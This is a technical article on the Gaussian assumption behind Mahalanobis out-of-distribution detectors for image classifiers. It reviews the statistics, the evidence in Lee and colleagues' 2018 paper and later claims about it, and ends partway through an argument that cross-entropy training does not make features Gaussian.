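# The Gaussian assumption in Mahalanobis out-of-distribution detectors, and when features trained with cross-entropy violate it

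## Background: classifier features, Gaussian classes and the Mahalanobis distance

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that do not come from a classifier's training distribution. Inputs that do are called in-distribution (ID). A Mahalanobis detector measures how far a classifier's internal features for an input lie from the features of the training classes. It assumes that each class's features form a Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method for deep networks.

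Out-of-distribution detection is needed because an ordinary classifier assigns one of its training classes to every input. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for the field, gives the example of an animal classifier shown an image of a car, for which every available label is wrong. The classifier's confidence doesn't reliably expose the mistake either. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network for handwritten digits and found an average predicted probability of 91%. A detector adds a score and a threshold, so that the surrounding system can reject the input. The system might then call in a person or switch to a safe state, as Müller and Hein (2025) suggest in *Mahalanobis++*. The Mahalanobis detector is post-hoc, meaning that it works on a trained network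 without retraining. This matters because the strongest networks often come from very large training runs that few users could repeat.

### From an input to a probability

A classification network turns an input $x$ into a vector $z = f(x)$ of $d$ numbers just before its last linear layer. These are the penultimate features, also called pre-logit features. The last layer has a weight vector $w_c$ and a bias $b_c$ for each class $c$, and computes one number per class, the logit:

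$$\ell_c = w_c^\top z + b_c .$$

The softmax function turns the $C$ logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P(y=c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\ell_c)}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} \exp(\ell_k)} .$$

Training usually minimises the cross-entropy, which for one example is $-\ln P(y \mid x)$, the negative log of the probability given to the correct class. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first class is correct, the loss is 0.41. Doubling all three logits keeps their order but raises the first probability to 0.87 and reduces the loss to 0.14. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute overconfidence to the exponential in the softmax, because small additions to the logits can change the probabilities a great deal.

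They nevertheless found the largest softmax probability useful as a detection score, since it tends to be lower on OOD inputs than on correctly classified ones. But it is a weak guide to distance from the training data, because it can be close to one for a feature vector that lies far from both the data and every boundary between classes. A score computed from $z$ itself can use the position of the training data, given a model of where those data lie.

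### Gaussian classes, LDA and QDA

The model in question is the multivariate Gaussian, or multivariate normal, distribution. In $d$ dimensions its density is

$$p(z) = \frac{1}{(2\pi)^{d/2}\,|\Sigma|^{1/2}} \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean, $\Sigma$ the $d \times d$ covariance matrix and $|\Sigma|$ its determinant. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries record how pairs of features vary together. Surfaces of equal density are ellipsoids around $\mu$.

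Statisticians used such distributions for classification long before neural networks. Suppose that the features of class $c$ follow a Gaussian with mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$, and that the class has prior probability $\pi_c$. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\ln P(y=c \mid z) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln|\Sigma_c| - \tfrac{1}{2}(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma_c^{-1}(z-\mu_c) + \ln \pi_c + \text{const}.$$

Quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA) chooses the class with the largest value, and its boundaries between classes are quadratic surfaces. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) adds the requirement that every class has the same covariance $\Sigma$. The determinant is then equal for all classes and drops out of the comparison, as does the term $z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$. What remains for each class is

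$$\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} z - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \ln \pi_c ,$$

which is linear in $z$, so the boundaries are flat. Ghojogh and Crowley (2019), in *Linear and Quadratic Discriminant Analysis*, point out that QDA is the optimal classifier if the classes really are Gaussian, and LDA if they are Gaussian with equal covariances. Both methods allow only one Gaussian per class, so a class made of two separate clusters does not fit.

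A Mahalanobis detector uses the LDA model, which assumes that the features of each class follow a multivariate normal distribution and that all classes have the same covariance matrix. Müller and Hein list these assumptions separately, and either can fail while the other holds. Classes may be Gaussian but have different covariances, or they may share a covariance but have much heavier tails than a Gaussian.

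Fitting the model takes one pass over the training features to find the means and another to find the covariance. The estimated mean $\hat\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of the $N_c$ training examples in class $c$. If $y_i$ is the class of example $i$, the displacement of its features from their class mean is $\delta_i = z_i - \hat\mu_{y_i}$. The estimated covariance averages over all $N$ training examples:

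$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \delta_i\,\delta_i^\top .$$

The shared covariance $\hat\Sigma$ is the average of the class covariances, weighted by class size. It describes the spread of features around their own class means and leaves out the spread of the means.

A practical reason for sharing the covariance matrix across classes is that a single class may have too few examples to estimate an invertible one. A covariance matrix estimated from $N_c$ examples has rank at most $N_c - 1$, so it has no inverse unless the class has more examples than there are feature dimensions. The image dataset ImageNet has 732 to 1,300 training images per class, and SwinV2-B, one of the networks that Müller and Hein study, has 1,024 features. The covariance matrix estimated from a class with 732 images is therefore not invertible, whereas the pooled estimate uses more than a million images.

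### The distance and the score

The squared Mahalanobis distance from a feature vector to a class mean is the quadratic expression in the exponent of the Gaussian:

$$D_c^2(z) = (z-\hat\mu_c)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1}(z-\hat\mu_c).$$

Papers on OOD detection often call this quantity the distance without taking the square root, which makes no difference to the ranking of inputs. The Mahalanobis score is minus the smallest squared distance to any class mean:

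$$M(x) = -\min_c D_c^2(f(x)).$$

A high score marks a familiar input, and the detector rejects anything at or below a threshold.

Under the Gaussian model, the log-density of class $c$ at $z$ is $-\tfrac{1}{2}D_c^2(z)$ plus a constant, which is the same for every class because the covariance is shared. Ranking inputs by $M(x)$ is therefore the same as ranking them by their density under the class that fits them best. If each class had its own covariance, the constant would vary with the determinant, and the distance alone would no longer rank the densities. If the features are not Gaussian, $M(x)$ is not guaranteed to follow the true density.

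### The distance as a sum over directions

A covariance matrix is symmetric, so it has $d$ perpendicular eigenvectors $u_1,\dots,u_d$ of length one, with eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$. The eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the centred training features along $u_j$. If all the eigenvalues are positive, the inverse matrix has the same eigenvectors and the eigenvalues $1/\lambda_j$. The distance then splits into separate terms:

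$$D_c^2(z) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{\left(u_j^\top (z-\hat\mu_c)\right)^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

Each term is the squared projection of the displacement from the class mean onto one eigenvector, divided by the variance in that direction. Directions with small variance therefore receive large weights, as Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026) note in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*. A displacement of one unit along an eigenvector adds 0.01 to the squared distance if the variance in that direction is 100, and 100 if the variance is 0.01. Directions in which the training features hardly vary can thus determine the score.

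A two-dimensional case shows how far this can depart from ordinary Euclidean distance. Let a class have its mean at the origin and the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its two features tend to rise and fall together. The eigenvectors are the diagonals $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, with variance 9, and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, with variance 1. Let $A = (3,3)$ and $B = (2,-2)$.

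| Point | Euclidean distance | Squared projection, variance 9 | Squared projection, variance 1 | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A = (3,3)$ | 4.24 | 18 | 0 | 18/9 = 2 |
| $B = (2,-2)$ | 2.83 | 0 | 8 | 8/1 = 8 |

Point $A$ is farther from the class mean in Euclidean distance, but $B$ is farther in Mahalanobis distance. Each feature has a standard deviation of 2.24, and both of $B$'s coordinates are within one standard deviation of the mean, so checking the features one at a time would not expose $B$ either. $B$ is unusual because one feature is high and the other is low, in a class where they normally move together.

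Dividing each projection by $\sqrt{\lambda_j}$ turns the shared covariance into the identity matrix. scikit-learn's *Linear and Quadratic Discriminant Analysis* calls this step sphering, and others call it whitening. Euclidean distance in the whitened space equals Mahalanobis distance in the original space.

### Linear maps and the chi-squared law

Refitting the detector after any invertible linear map of the features leaves all its distances unchanged. If $A$ is an invertible matrix and every feature vector $z$ becomes $Az$, the fitted means become $A\hat\mu_c$ and the covariance becomes $A\hat\Sigma A^\top$. The new squared distance is

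$$(z-\hat\mu_c)^\top A^\top \left(A\hat\Sigma A^\top\right)^{-1} A\,(z-\hat\mu_c) = (z-\hat\mu_c)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1}(z-\hat\mu_c).$$

Rotating the features, changing their units or whitening them in advance therefore does not change a Mahalanobis detector's scores, apart from rounding error. A change to the features can alter the scores only if it is nonlinear or discards dimensions. L2 normalisation is nonlinear because it divides each feature vector by its own Euclidean length, which varies between inputs.

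The Gaussian assumption also implies that the squared distance from $z$ to its class mean follows a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, which has mean $d$ and variance $2d$. If $z$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma$, its centred projections onto the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ are independent normal variables with variances $\lambda_j$. Dividing each by $\sqrt{\lambda_j}$ gives $d$ independent standard normal variables. The squared distance is the sum of their squares, which is chi-squared by definition.

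In the two-dimensional example, 37% of the class should lie further out than $A$ and only 1.8% further out than $B$. A threshold that keeps 95% of the class is at a squared distance of 5.99, so it accepts $A$ and rejects $B$. In high dimensions, the squared distances should vary much less relative to their mean. For 1,024 features they should average 1,024 with a standard deviation of about 45, and 95% of them should fall below roughly 1,100. Almost no member of the class should be near the class mean, although the density is highest there. An input with a squared distance of 500 would therefore be very unusual for a Gaussian class, but its Mahalanobis score would rank it as more in-distribution than nearly every real member.

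When $\hat\Sigma$ comes from the formula above, the squared distances of the training features to their own class means average exactly $d$, whatever the shape of the distribution. The average is therefore no evidence for the Gaussian assumption, and only the spread and tails of the squared distances can reveal a departure from it. Even for Gaussian features, the chi-squared law holds exactly only for the distance to the input's own class, computed with the true mean and covariance. A detector uses estimates and takes the minimum over all classes.

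### Measuring a detector

The two most common metrics are AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the detector scores a random ID input as more familiar than a random OOD input. It is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

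AUROC and FPR95 can give quite different impressions of the same detector. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) tested the largest softmax probability as a detector on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with cropped images from another dataset as the OOD inputs. The AUROC was 95.3%, but the FPR95 was 34.7%, meaning the detector accepted about a third of the OOD images as in-distribution. The paper's own method, ODIN, which rescales the logits and slightly perturbs the input, raised the AUROC to 99.1% and lowered the FPR95 to 4.3%.

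Conventions for these metrics vary slightly. Lee and colleagues report the share of OOD inputs rejected at the same threshold, which is 100% minus FPR95. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positive class, whereas most work on Mahalanobis detectors treats ID inputs as positive. Hendrycks and Gimpel show that swapping the classes leaves AUROC unchanged if the sign of the score is also reversed. FPR95 can still change, because the threshold is then set to classify 95% of OOD inputs correctly instead of 95% of ID inputs.

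Both metrics depend only on the order of the scores. Evaluators set the FPR95 threshold from the scores of actual ID inputs, so they don't need the chi-squared distribution. Features can therefore violate the Gaussian assumption badly without worsening either metric, as long as OOD inputs still score below ID ones.

### Datasets, near-OOD and far-OOD

Most of the experiments use a few image datasets. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck, and 50,000 of the images are for training (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). CIFAR-100 has the same number of images, of the same size, in 100 classes. SVHN has more than 600,000 images of digits from house numbers in Google Street View (SVHN dataset card, Hugging Face). The most widely used version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes of photographs, with 1,281,167 images for training and 50,000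 for validation.

A dataset can be ID in one experiment and OOD in another. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training classes, and far-OOD inputs clearly differ from them. Zhang and colleagues group the test sets as follows.

| ID dataset | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
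| ImageNet | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

For the CIFAR datasets, the OOD images are grouped by content. The near-OOD images show distinct objects, as CIFAR images do, while the far-OOD images show digits, surface patterns or whole scenes. The 1,203 images that overlapped with the CIFAR classes were removed from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

ImageNet's classes are so varied that Zhang and colleagues found no clear way to sort the other datasets by meaning, so they sorted them by how well existing detectors performed. They put SSB-hard (49,000 images from 980 other categories of the larger ImageNet-21K collection) and NINCO (5,879 hand-selected images) in the near group because detectors did worse on them. Detectors therefore score lower on near-OOD data for ImageNet partly because of how the datasets were grouped, and the lower score alone cannot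 show that resemblance to the training classes causes detectors to fail.

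## 2018: the argument that softmax features should be Gaussian

Mahalanobis distances can be computed from any features, but they are guaranteed to follow the density of the training data only if the Gaussian model is right. Lee and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect Gaussian features. A classifier that models every class as a Gaussian with a shared covariance computes its class probabilities with the same formula as a softmax layer, so features trained under a softmax layer might be Gaussian too.

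### From Gaussian classes to softmax weights

Comparing classes under LDA leaves only a linear function of $z$ for each class, because the quadratic term $z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$ is the same for all of them. The same happens to the class probabilities. In Bayes' rule, the quadratic term contributes the factor $\exp(-\tfrac12 z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z)$ to the numerator and to every term of the denominator, so it cancels. What remains is a softmax over the linear functions, with weights and biases

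$$w_c = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c , \qquad b_c = -\tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \ln \pi_c .$$

A softmax layer can therefore reproduce the LDA probabilities exactly. On their conference poster, Lee and colleagues call this correspondence well known.

The cancelled term matters for detection. Take the two-dimensional covariance matrix from the earlier example and two equally likely classes with means at the origin and $(3,3)$. The second class's logit minus the first's is $(z_1+z_2)/3 - 1$. This equals $-1$ at both $(2,-2)$ and $(20,-20)$, so the softmax probability of the first class is 0.73 at both points, although the squared distance to the nearest mean rises from 8 to 800. A Mahalanobis detector recovers this distance by estimating the means and covariance from the training features.

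The argument so far runs from Gaussian features to a softmax layer. The detector relies on the reverse inference, from a trained softmax layer to Gaussian features. Lee and colleagues presented this as a hypothesis, writing that the features "might also follow the class-conditional Gaussian distribution", and looked to experiments for support. They were right to be cautious, because features that are not Gaussian can produce the same softmax probabilities. Earlier that year, *Rethinking Feature Distribution for Loss Functions in Image Classification* (2018) had noted that a classification loss alone does not explicitly drive features towards a mixture of Gaussians.

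### The full detector

The score from the penultimate features is only one part of the detector that Lee and colleagues proposed. They used two kinds of convolutional network, a 100-layer DenseNet and a 34-layer ResNet, both built from blocks of layers. Each block outputs a set of channels, each a small grid of numbers. Averaging each grid gives one number per channel, and these numbers form the block's feature vector. They fitted class means and a shared covariance to these vectors separately for each block.

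For a test input $x$, the detector goes through the following steps at each chosen layer $\ell$:

1. It finds the class $\hat c$ whose mean is nearest in squared Mahalanobis distance $D^2_{\ell,c}(x)$.
2. It changes the input slightly to reduce that distance: $\hat x = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x D^2_{\ell,\hat c}(x)\right)$.
3. It computes the Mahalanobis score $M_\ell(\hat x)$ of the changed input.

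The final score is a weighted sum of the layer scores, $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell$. A logistic regression trained to separate ID from OOD examples sets the weights $\alpha_\ell$, and it can give almost no weight to a layer whose score is uninformative. The second step moves each input value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that brings the features closer to the class mean. This helps only if ID inputs gain more from the change than OOD inputs do. ODIN makes a similar change, but to raise the largest softmax probability.

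The theoretical argument applies only to the penultimate features, because only they feed directly into the softmax layer. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (2020) points out that Lee and colleagues used the Gaussian model throughout the network, and reports that features further from the output may be far from Gaussian. Yet in the 2018 experiments with DenseNet, scores from earlier layers, where the argument gives no reason to expect Gaussian classes, often detected OOD images better than scores from the final features.

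The logistic regression also needs examples of OOD inputs. In the main experiments, Lee and colleagues tuned the detector on 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from the OOD dataset they tested on, and kept these images out of the test set. They also used these images to choose $\varepsilon$ from eleven values between 0 and 0.2. A deployed system rarely has such OOD examples, so they also tried tuning on ID images and adversarial versions of them. They made the adversarial images with the fast gradient sign method, which changes an image in the direction that increases the classifier's loss.

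### What the classification accuracy shows

To test their hypothesis, Lee and colleagues replaced the softmax layer with a rule that assigns each test image to the class with the nearest mean in Mahalanobis distance. If the features fit the LDA model, this rule should classify well. For ImageNet they also included the class frequencies.

| Network | Dataset | Softmax accuracy (%) | Mahalanobis accuracy (%) |
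|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | 95.16 | 94.76 |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | 77.64 | 74.01 |
| DenseNet | SVHN | 96.42 | 96.32 |
| ResNet, 34 layers | CIFAR-10 | 93.61 | 94.13 |
| ResNet, 34 layers | CIFAR-100 | 78.08 | 77.86 |
| ResNet, 34 layers | SVHN | 96.62 | 96.58 |
| ResNet, 18 layers | ImageNet | 68.69 | 63.32 |
| ResNet, 101 layers | ImageNet | 75.66 | 73.49 |

On the small-image datasets, the two accuracies differ by about half a percentage point or less in five of six cases. Lee and colleagues found this striking, because a generative classifier trained from scratch usually does much worse than a softmax classifier.

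High accuracy shows that the class means are far apart relative to the spread of the features around them, but not that the classes are Gaussian. Suppose two classes have means at $(-10,0)$ and $(10,0)$, and the features of each class lie evenly on a circle of radius 1 around its mean. Choosing the nearest mean classifies every example correctly, although neither class is close to Gaussian. The shared covariance is half the identity matrix, so every training feature has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 2 from its class mean. An input whose features fall on a class mean would get the best possible score, even though no training features lie there.

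Penn State's course page *9.2.7* illustrates the same point about LDA with simulated examples. In one, each of two classes consists of two Gaussian clusters, and the classes have different covariances. This violates LDA's assumptions that each class is Gaussian and that the classes share a covariance, yet the LDA boundary is very close to the ideal one. In another example, LDA does badly because one class splits into two pieces on either side of the other. To classify well, LDA needs the classes to form separate masses, whatever their exact shape.

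The gaps in the table are, if anything, evidence against an exact fit. If the features were Gaussian with a shared covariance, and the estimates were accurate, LDA would be optimal and a softmax layer could not be more accurate. But the softmax layer was 3.6 points better with DenseNet on CIFAR-100 and 5.4 points better with the smaller ResNet on ImageNet. Estimation error, or a difference between training and test features, could explain part of these gaps. Lee and colleagues observed that the ImageNet gap was smaller for the network with the higher training accuracy and attributed this to stronger features.

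Lee and colleagues also offered a way to recover the lost accuracy. If the trained softmax layer were the LDA classifier, its weights $w_c$ would match $\hat\Sigma^{-1}\hat\mu_c$, apart from a vector added to every class's weights. They computed a second set of means, $\hat\Sigma w_c$, from the trained weights and blended the resulting classifier with the one based on the empirical means. The blend raised DenseNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 74.01% to 77.71%, so the trained layer and the fitted Gaussians evidently made some different predictions there.

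The other direct evidence was a t-SNE plot, which draws high-dimensional points in two dimensions while trying to keep close neighbours together. The ten CIFAR-10 classes appeared as clearly separate groups. This is further evidence that the classes are separated in feature space, but the plot cannot show whether each group is Gaussian, because t-SNE distorts shapes and densities.

### Detection results

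The detector performed very well for 2018. Lee and colleagues measured each component's contribution using a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD dataset.

| Detector | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 89.9 | 67.5 |
| ODIN | 96.7 | 13.5 |
| Mahalanobis, final features only | 93.9 | 45.5 |
| with input perturbation | 98.3 | 7.7 |
| with several layers | 98.4 | 8.6 |
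| with both | 99.1 | 3.6 |

The Gaussian argument directly supports only the version that uses the final features alone. That version beat the largest softmax probability but did much worse than ODIN, and the detector beat ODIN only with the perturbation or the additional layers. In a separate comparison, with Tiny ImageNet as the OOD dataset, Mahalanobis distance did better than Euclidean distance. This suggests that the covariance carries useful information, but it can do so even if the classes aren't Gaussian.

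Across 18 combinations of network, ID dataset and OOD dataset, the full detector had a higher AUROC than both earlier methods, whichever way Lee and colleagues tuned it. The size of the advantage depended on the tuning data, as the ResNet results show.

| ID dataset | OOD dataset | Largest softmax probability | ODIN, tuned on OOD | Mahalanobis, tuned on OOD | ODIN, tuned on adversarial | Mahalanobis, tuned on adversarial |
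|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 89.9 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 86.5 | 95.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 91.0 | 94.0 | 99.5 | 93.9 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 91.0 | 94.1 | 99.7 | 93.7 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 79.5 | 93.9 | 98.4 | 72.0 | 84.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 77.2 | 87.6 | 98.2 | 83.6 | 87.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 75.8 | 85.6 | 98.2 | 81.9 | 82.3 |

For ResNet on CIFAR-100, switching to adversarial tuning lowered the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by 10 to 16 percentage points. With SVHN as the OOD dataset, its FPR95 rose from 8.1% to 58.1%. DenseNet was less sensitive, and its AUROC never fell by more than 5.4 points. Some of the best ResNet results therefore depended on a logistic regression trained on the same type of OOD image as the test, so they are weak evidence about the shape of the feature distribution.

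### The reviewers' doubts

NeurIPS accepted Lee and colleagues' paper and published its three reviews. The first reviewer found the work technically sound and the evaluation exhaustive. The second praised its simplicity but complained that it did not analyze whether the Gaussian assumption was reasonable. This reviewer expected the assumption to fail except very deep in the network, which would undermine the combined score, and asked why all classes should have the same covariance. The reviewer also objected to tuning on known OOD data, because this turns detection into an ordinary two-class problem, but said the results with adversarial tuning seemed "pretty interesting".

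The third reviewer found the improvement surprisingly large and wanted an explanation beyond the t-SNE plot. It was unclear whether the gain came from the Mahalanobis distance, the use of internal features, the combination of layers or the logistic regression. After reading the authors' reply, the second reviewer still wanted clearer justifications and the third more controlled experiments. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) later examined why the score works.

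### How the hypothesis became an accepted result

Later authors often described the 2018 evidence as stronger than it was. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) presents classification by Mahalanobis distance as a check on the assumptions and concludes that its accuracy, comparable to or better than softmax's, "supports the assumptions". The support is weak because, although very poor accuracy would have counted against the assumptions, features with many other distributions would have passed the same check.

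Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, go further and write that Lee and colleagues "empirically validated" the assumption. They then build a theory on it. If the classes are Gaussian, equally likely and share a covariance, the ideal detector sets a threshold on the density of the whole mixture, which adds up the contributions of all classes. The Mahalanobis score uses only the nearest class. Morteza and Li propose a score called GEM, which includes them all:

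$$\mathrm{GEM}(x) = \ln \sum_{c=1}^{C} \exp\!\left(-\tfrac12 D_c^2(f(x))\right).$$

Under their assumptions, GEM equals the log-density of the features plus a constant. They prove that thresholding GEM reproduces the ideal detector, whereas thresholding the Mahalanobis score does not in general.

The practical difference is small. The sum is at least as large as its largest term and at most $C$ times as large, so

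$$-\tfrac12\min_c D_c^2 \;\le\; \mathrm{GEM} \;\le\; -\tfrac12\min_c D_c^2 + \ln C .$$

With 100 classes, GEM and the Mahalanobis score can differ by at most 4.6, once the Mahalanobis score is halved to put it on the same scale. By comparison, half the squared distance to the correct class would average 512 for Gaussian features with 1,024 dimensions. GEM is provably better under the Gaussian assumption, but it did not improve on the Mahalanobis score in Morteza and Li's experiments. Averaged over six OOD datasets, GEM had an FPR95 of 57.03% on CIFAR-100, against 57.01% for the Mahalanobis score, and 37.21% on CIFAR-10, against 36.96%.

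Morteza and Li also prove bounds on how well GEM separates ID from OOD inputs. The bounds further assume that the OOD features follow a Gaussian with the same covariance. As the OOD mean moves away from all the class means, the expected value of the exponentiated score on OOD inputs falls towards zero. If the OOD mean is equally far from every class mean, the expected difference between ID and OOD scores goes to zero as that distance does. In their simulations, which drew features from Gaussians, detection became harder with more dimensions and more classes. The bounds do not extend to a network whose features violate the Gaussian assumption.

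Papers in other fields also presented the argument less cautiously than the original did. *CAFA* (2022), a method for adapting classifiers to new data at test time, describes the derivation as a theoretical justification of Gaussian features, though it concludes only that features "may follow" a Gaussian. *Progressive Transformation Learning for Leveraging Virtual Images in Training* (2022) states without qualification that earlier work "shows" that a Gaussian can model a softmax classifier's feature space.

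Some recent descriptions are more careful. *MahaVar* (2026) presents Gaussian classes with a shared covariance as an assumption of the detector. *ReMaD* (2026) describes a weaker requirement, that a trained classifier clusters the samples of each class in its feature space. The 2018 accuracy experiments are much better evidence for this clustering than for Gaussian classes.

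## Why cross-entropy training does not guarantee Gaussian features

Lee and colleagues inferred from the softmax formula that features might be Gaussian. The inference fails even in its most favourable case, when the softmax probabilities are exactly right, because very different feature distributions can have the same $P(y=c\mid z)$. The probabilities are exactly right when, among all inputs with feature vector $z$, the fraction in class $c$ equals $P(y=c\mid z)$. Cross-entropy training works towards this, since for any fixed distribution of features and labels the expected loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones.

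### Many feature distributions fit one softmax layer

Let $p(z)$ be the density of features from all classes together, and $\pi_c$ the share of inputs in class $c$. Bayes' rule gives the density of a single class as $p(z\mid c) = P(y=c\mid z)\,p(z)/\pi_c$. Inserting the softmax formula gives

$$p(z\mid c) = \frac{1}{\pi_c}\, g(z)\, \exp(w_c^\top z + b_c), \qquad g(z) = \frac{p(z)}{\sum_k \exp(w_k^\top z + b_k)} .$$

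The function $g$ is the same for every class. The classes differ only in the exponential factor and a constant.

The argument also runs backwards. Take any function $g$ that is never negative and for which every product $g(z)\exp(w_c^\top z + b_c)$ has a finite, positive integral. Scale $g$ so that the $C$ integrals add up to one, and let $\pi_c$ be the integral for class $c$. The formula then defines a proper density for each class, and Bayes' rule returns the softmax:

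$$\frac{\pi_c\, p(z\mid c)}{\sum_k \pi_k\, p(z\mid k)} = \frac{g(z)\exp(w_c^\top z + b_c)}{\sum_k g(z)\exp(w_k^\top z + b_k)} = \frac{\exp(w_c^\top z + b_c)}{\sum_k \exp(w_k^\top z + b_k)} .$$

Here $g$ cancels, just as the quadratic term cancels in LDA. The function $g$ can be flat inside a box and zero outside, or consist of several separate bumps. It must fall off fast enough to keep the integrals finite in directions along which the class weights differ, but in other directions its tails can be as heavy as those of any probability distribution.

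In *An Analysis of Logistic Models*, Banerjee proves that the log-odds between classes are linear in the features $z$, up to a constant, if and only if all the class densities belong to one exponential family. Such a family consists of the densities obtained by multiplying a base density by $\exp(\theta^\top z)$ and rescaling. Statisticians already knew that a shared exponential family gives linear log-odds, and Banerjee added the converse. The base density is arbitrary, so Gaussian classes with a shared covariance are only one special case.

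Suppose that class 1 is Gaussian with mean $\mu_1$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Under an exact softmax, the density of any other class is proportional to $\exp((w_c-w_1)^\top z)$ times that of class 1. Completing the square gives

$$p(z\mid c) = \mathcal N\big(z;\ \mu_1 + \Sigma(w_c - w_1),\ \Sigma\big).$$

Therefore, if one class is Gaussian, all the others are Gaussian with the same covariance. This happens only when $g$ is the exponential of a quadratic function. A linear softmax layer cannot give exact class probabilities for Gaussian classes with different covariances, because the log-ratio of their densities contains a quadratic term.

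Features can be far from Gaussian even when a softmax layer gives exactly the right class probabilities. For example, suppose two classes are equally common and a single feature follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 in class A and mean 3 in class B. For $z \ge 0$ the densities are $e^{-z}$ and $\tfrac13 e^{-z/3}$. The log of the ratio of B's density to A's is $\tfrac23 z - \ln 3$, which is linear in $z$, so a softmax layer can represent the class probabilities exactly. Yet both densities are highest at zero and have a long right tail, and their variances are 1 and 9. A Mahalanobis detector would use a shared variance of 5.

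### Logistic regression and discriminant analysis

A softmax layer on fixed features is a form of logistic regression, and statisticians have long compared logistic regression with LDA. Both methods can produce the same class probabilities, but they fit different quantities. The log of the joint density of a feature vector and its label splits into two terms:

$$\ln p(z,y) = \ln P(y\mid z) + \ln p(z).$$

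LDA chooses its parameters to maximise the sum of $\log p(y \mid z) + \log p(z)$ over the training data. Logistic regression maximises only the $\log p(y \mid z)$ term, which is the same as minimising cross-entropy, and does not model $p(z)$.

When LDA's extra assumption is correct, and the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, LDA uses data more efficiently than logistic regression, as Bradley Efron showed in 1975. In *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2001), Ng and Jordan call normal discriminant analysis and logistic regression a generative-discriminative pair, meaning that they share a family of models and differ only in the fitting criterion. They show that with unlimited data, the discriminative member of such a pair makes no more classification errors than the generative one, whatever the true distribution. However, the generative member may need far fewer examples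 to approach the error rate it would reach with unlimited data. For naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class, the number of examples needed can grow with the logarithm of the number of features, while logistic regression needs a number proportional to the number of features.

Logistic regression works whether or not the classes are Gaussian, so a softmax layer's success is little evidence that they are. But a neural network learns its features along with the last layer, so the loss might make each class's features Gaussian even though the softmax formula does not require it. The gradient of the loss shows how training changes the features.

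### The gradient with respect to the features

For an example with correct class $y$, the cross-entropy is

$$L = -w_y^\top z - b_y + \ln \sum_k \exp(w_k^\top z + b_k).$$

Differentiating the logarithm gives each class's weight vector multiplied by its softmax probability $P_k$. Because the probabilities add up to one, the gradient becomes

$$\nabla_z L = \sum_k P_k w_k - w_y = \sum_{k\ne y} P_k\,(w_k - w_y).$$

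Yuan, Yang and Zhang (2017) derive the same expression in *Feature Incay for Representation Regularization*. A small step against the gradient moves the feature vector along $w_y - w_k$ for each wrong class $k$, moving it further for classes with higher predicted probability. The gradient of a Gaussian log-density is $-\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_y)$, so following it would pull every feature vector back towards its class mean, more strongly the further away it lies. The cross-entropy gradient has no such term, since it does not contain the class mean or covariance.

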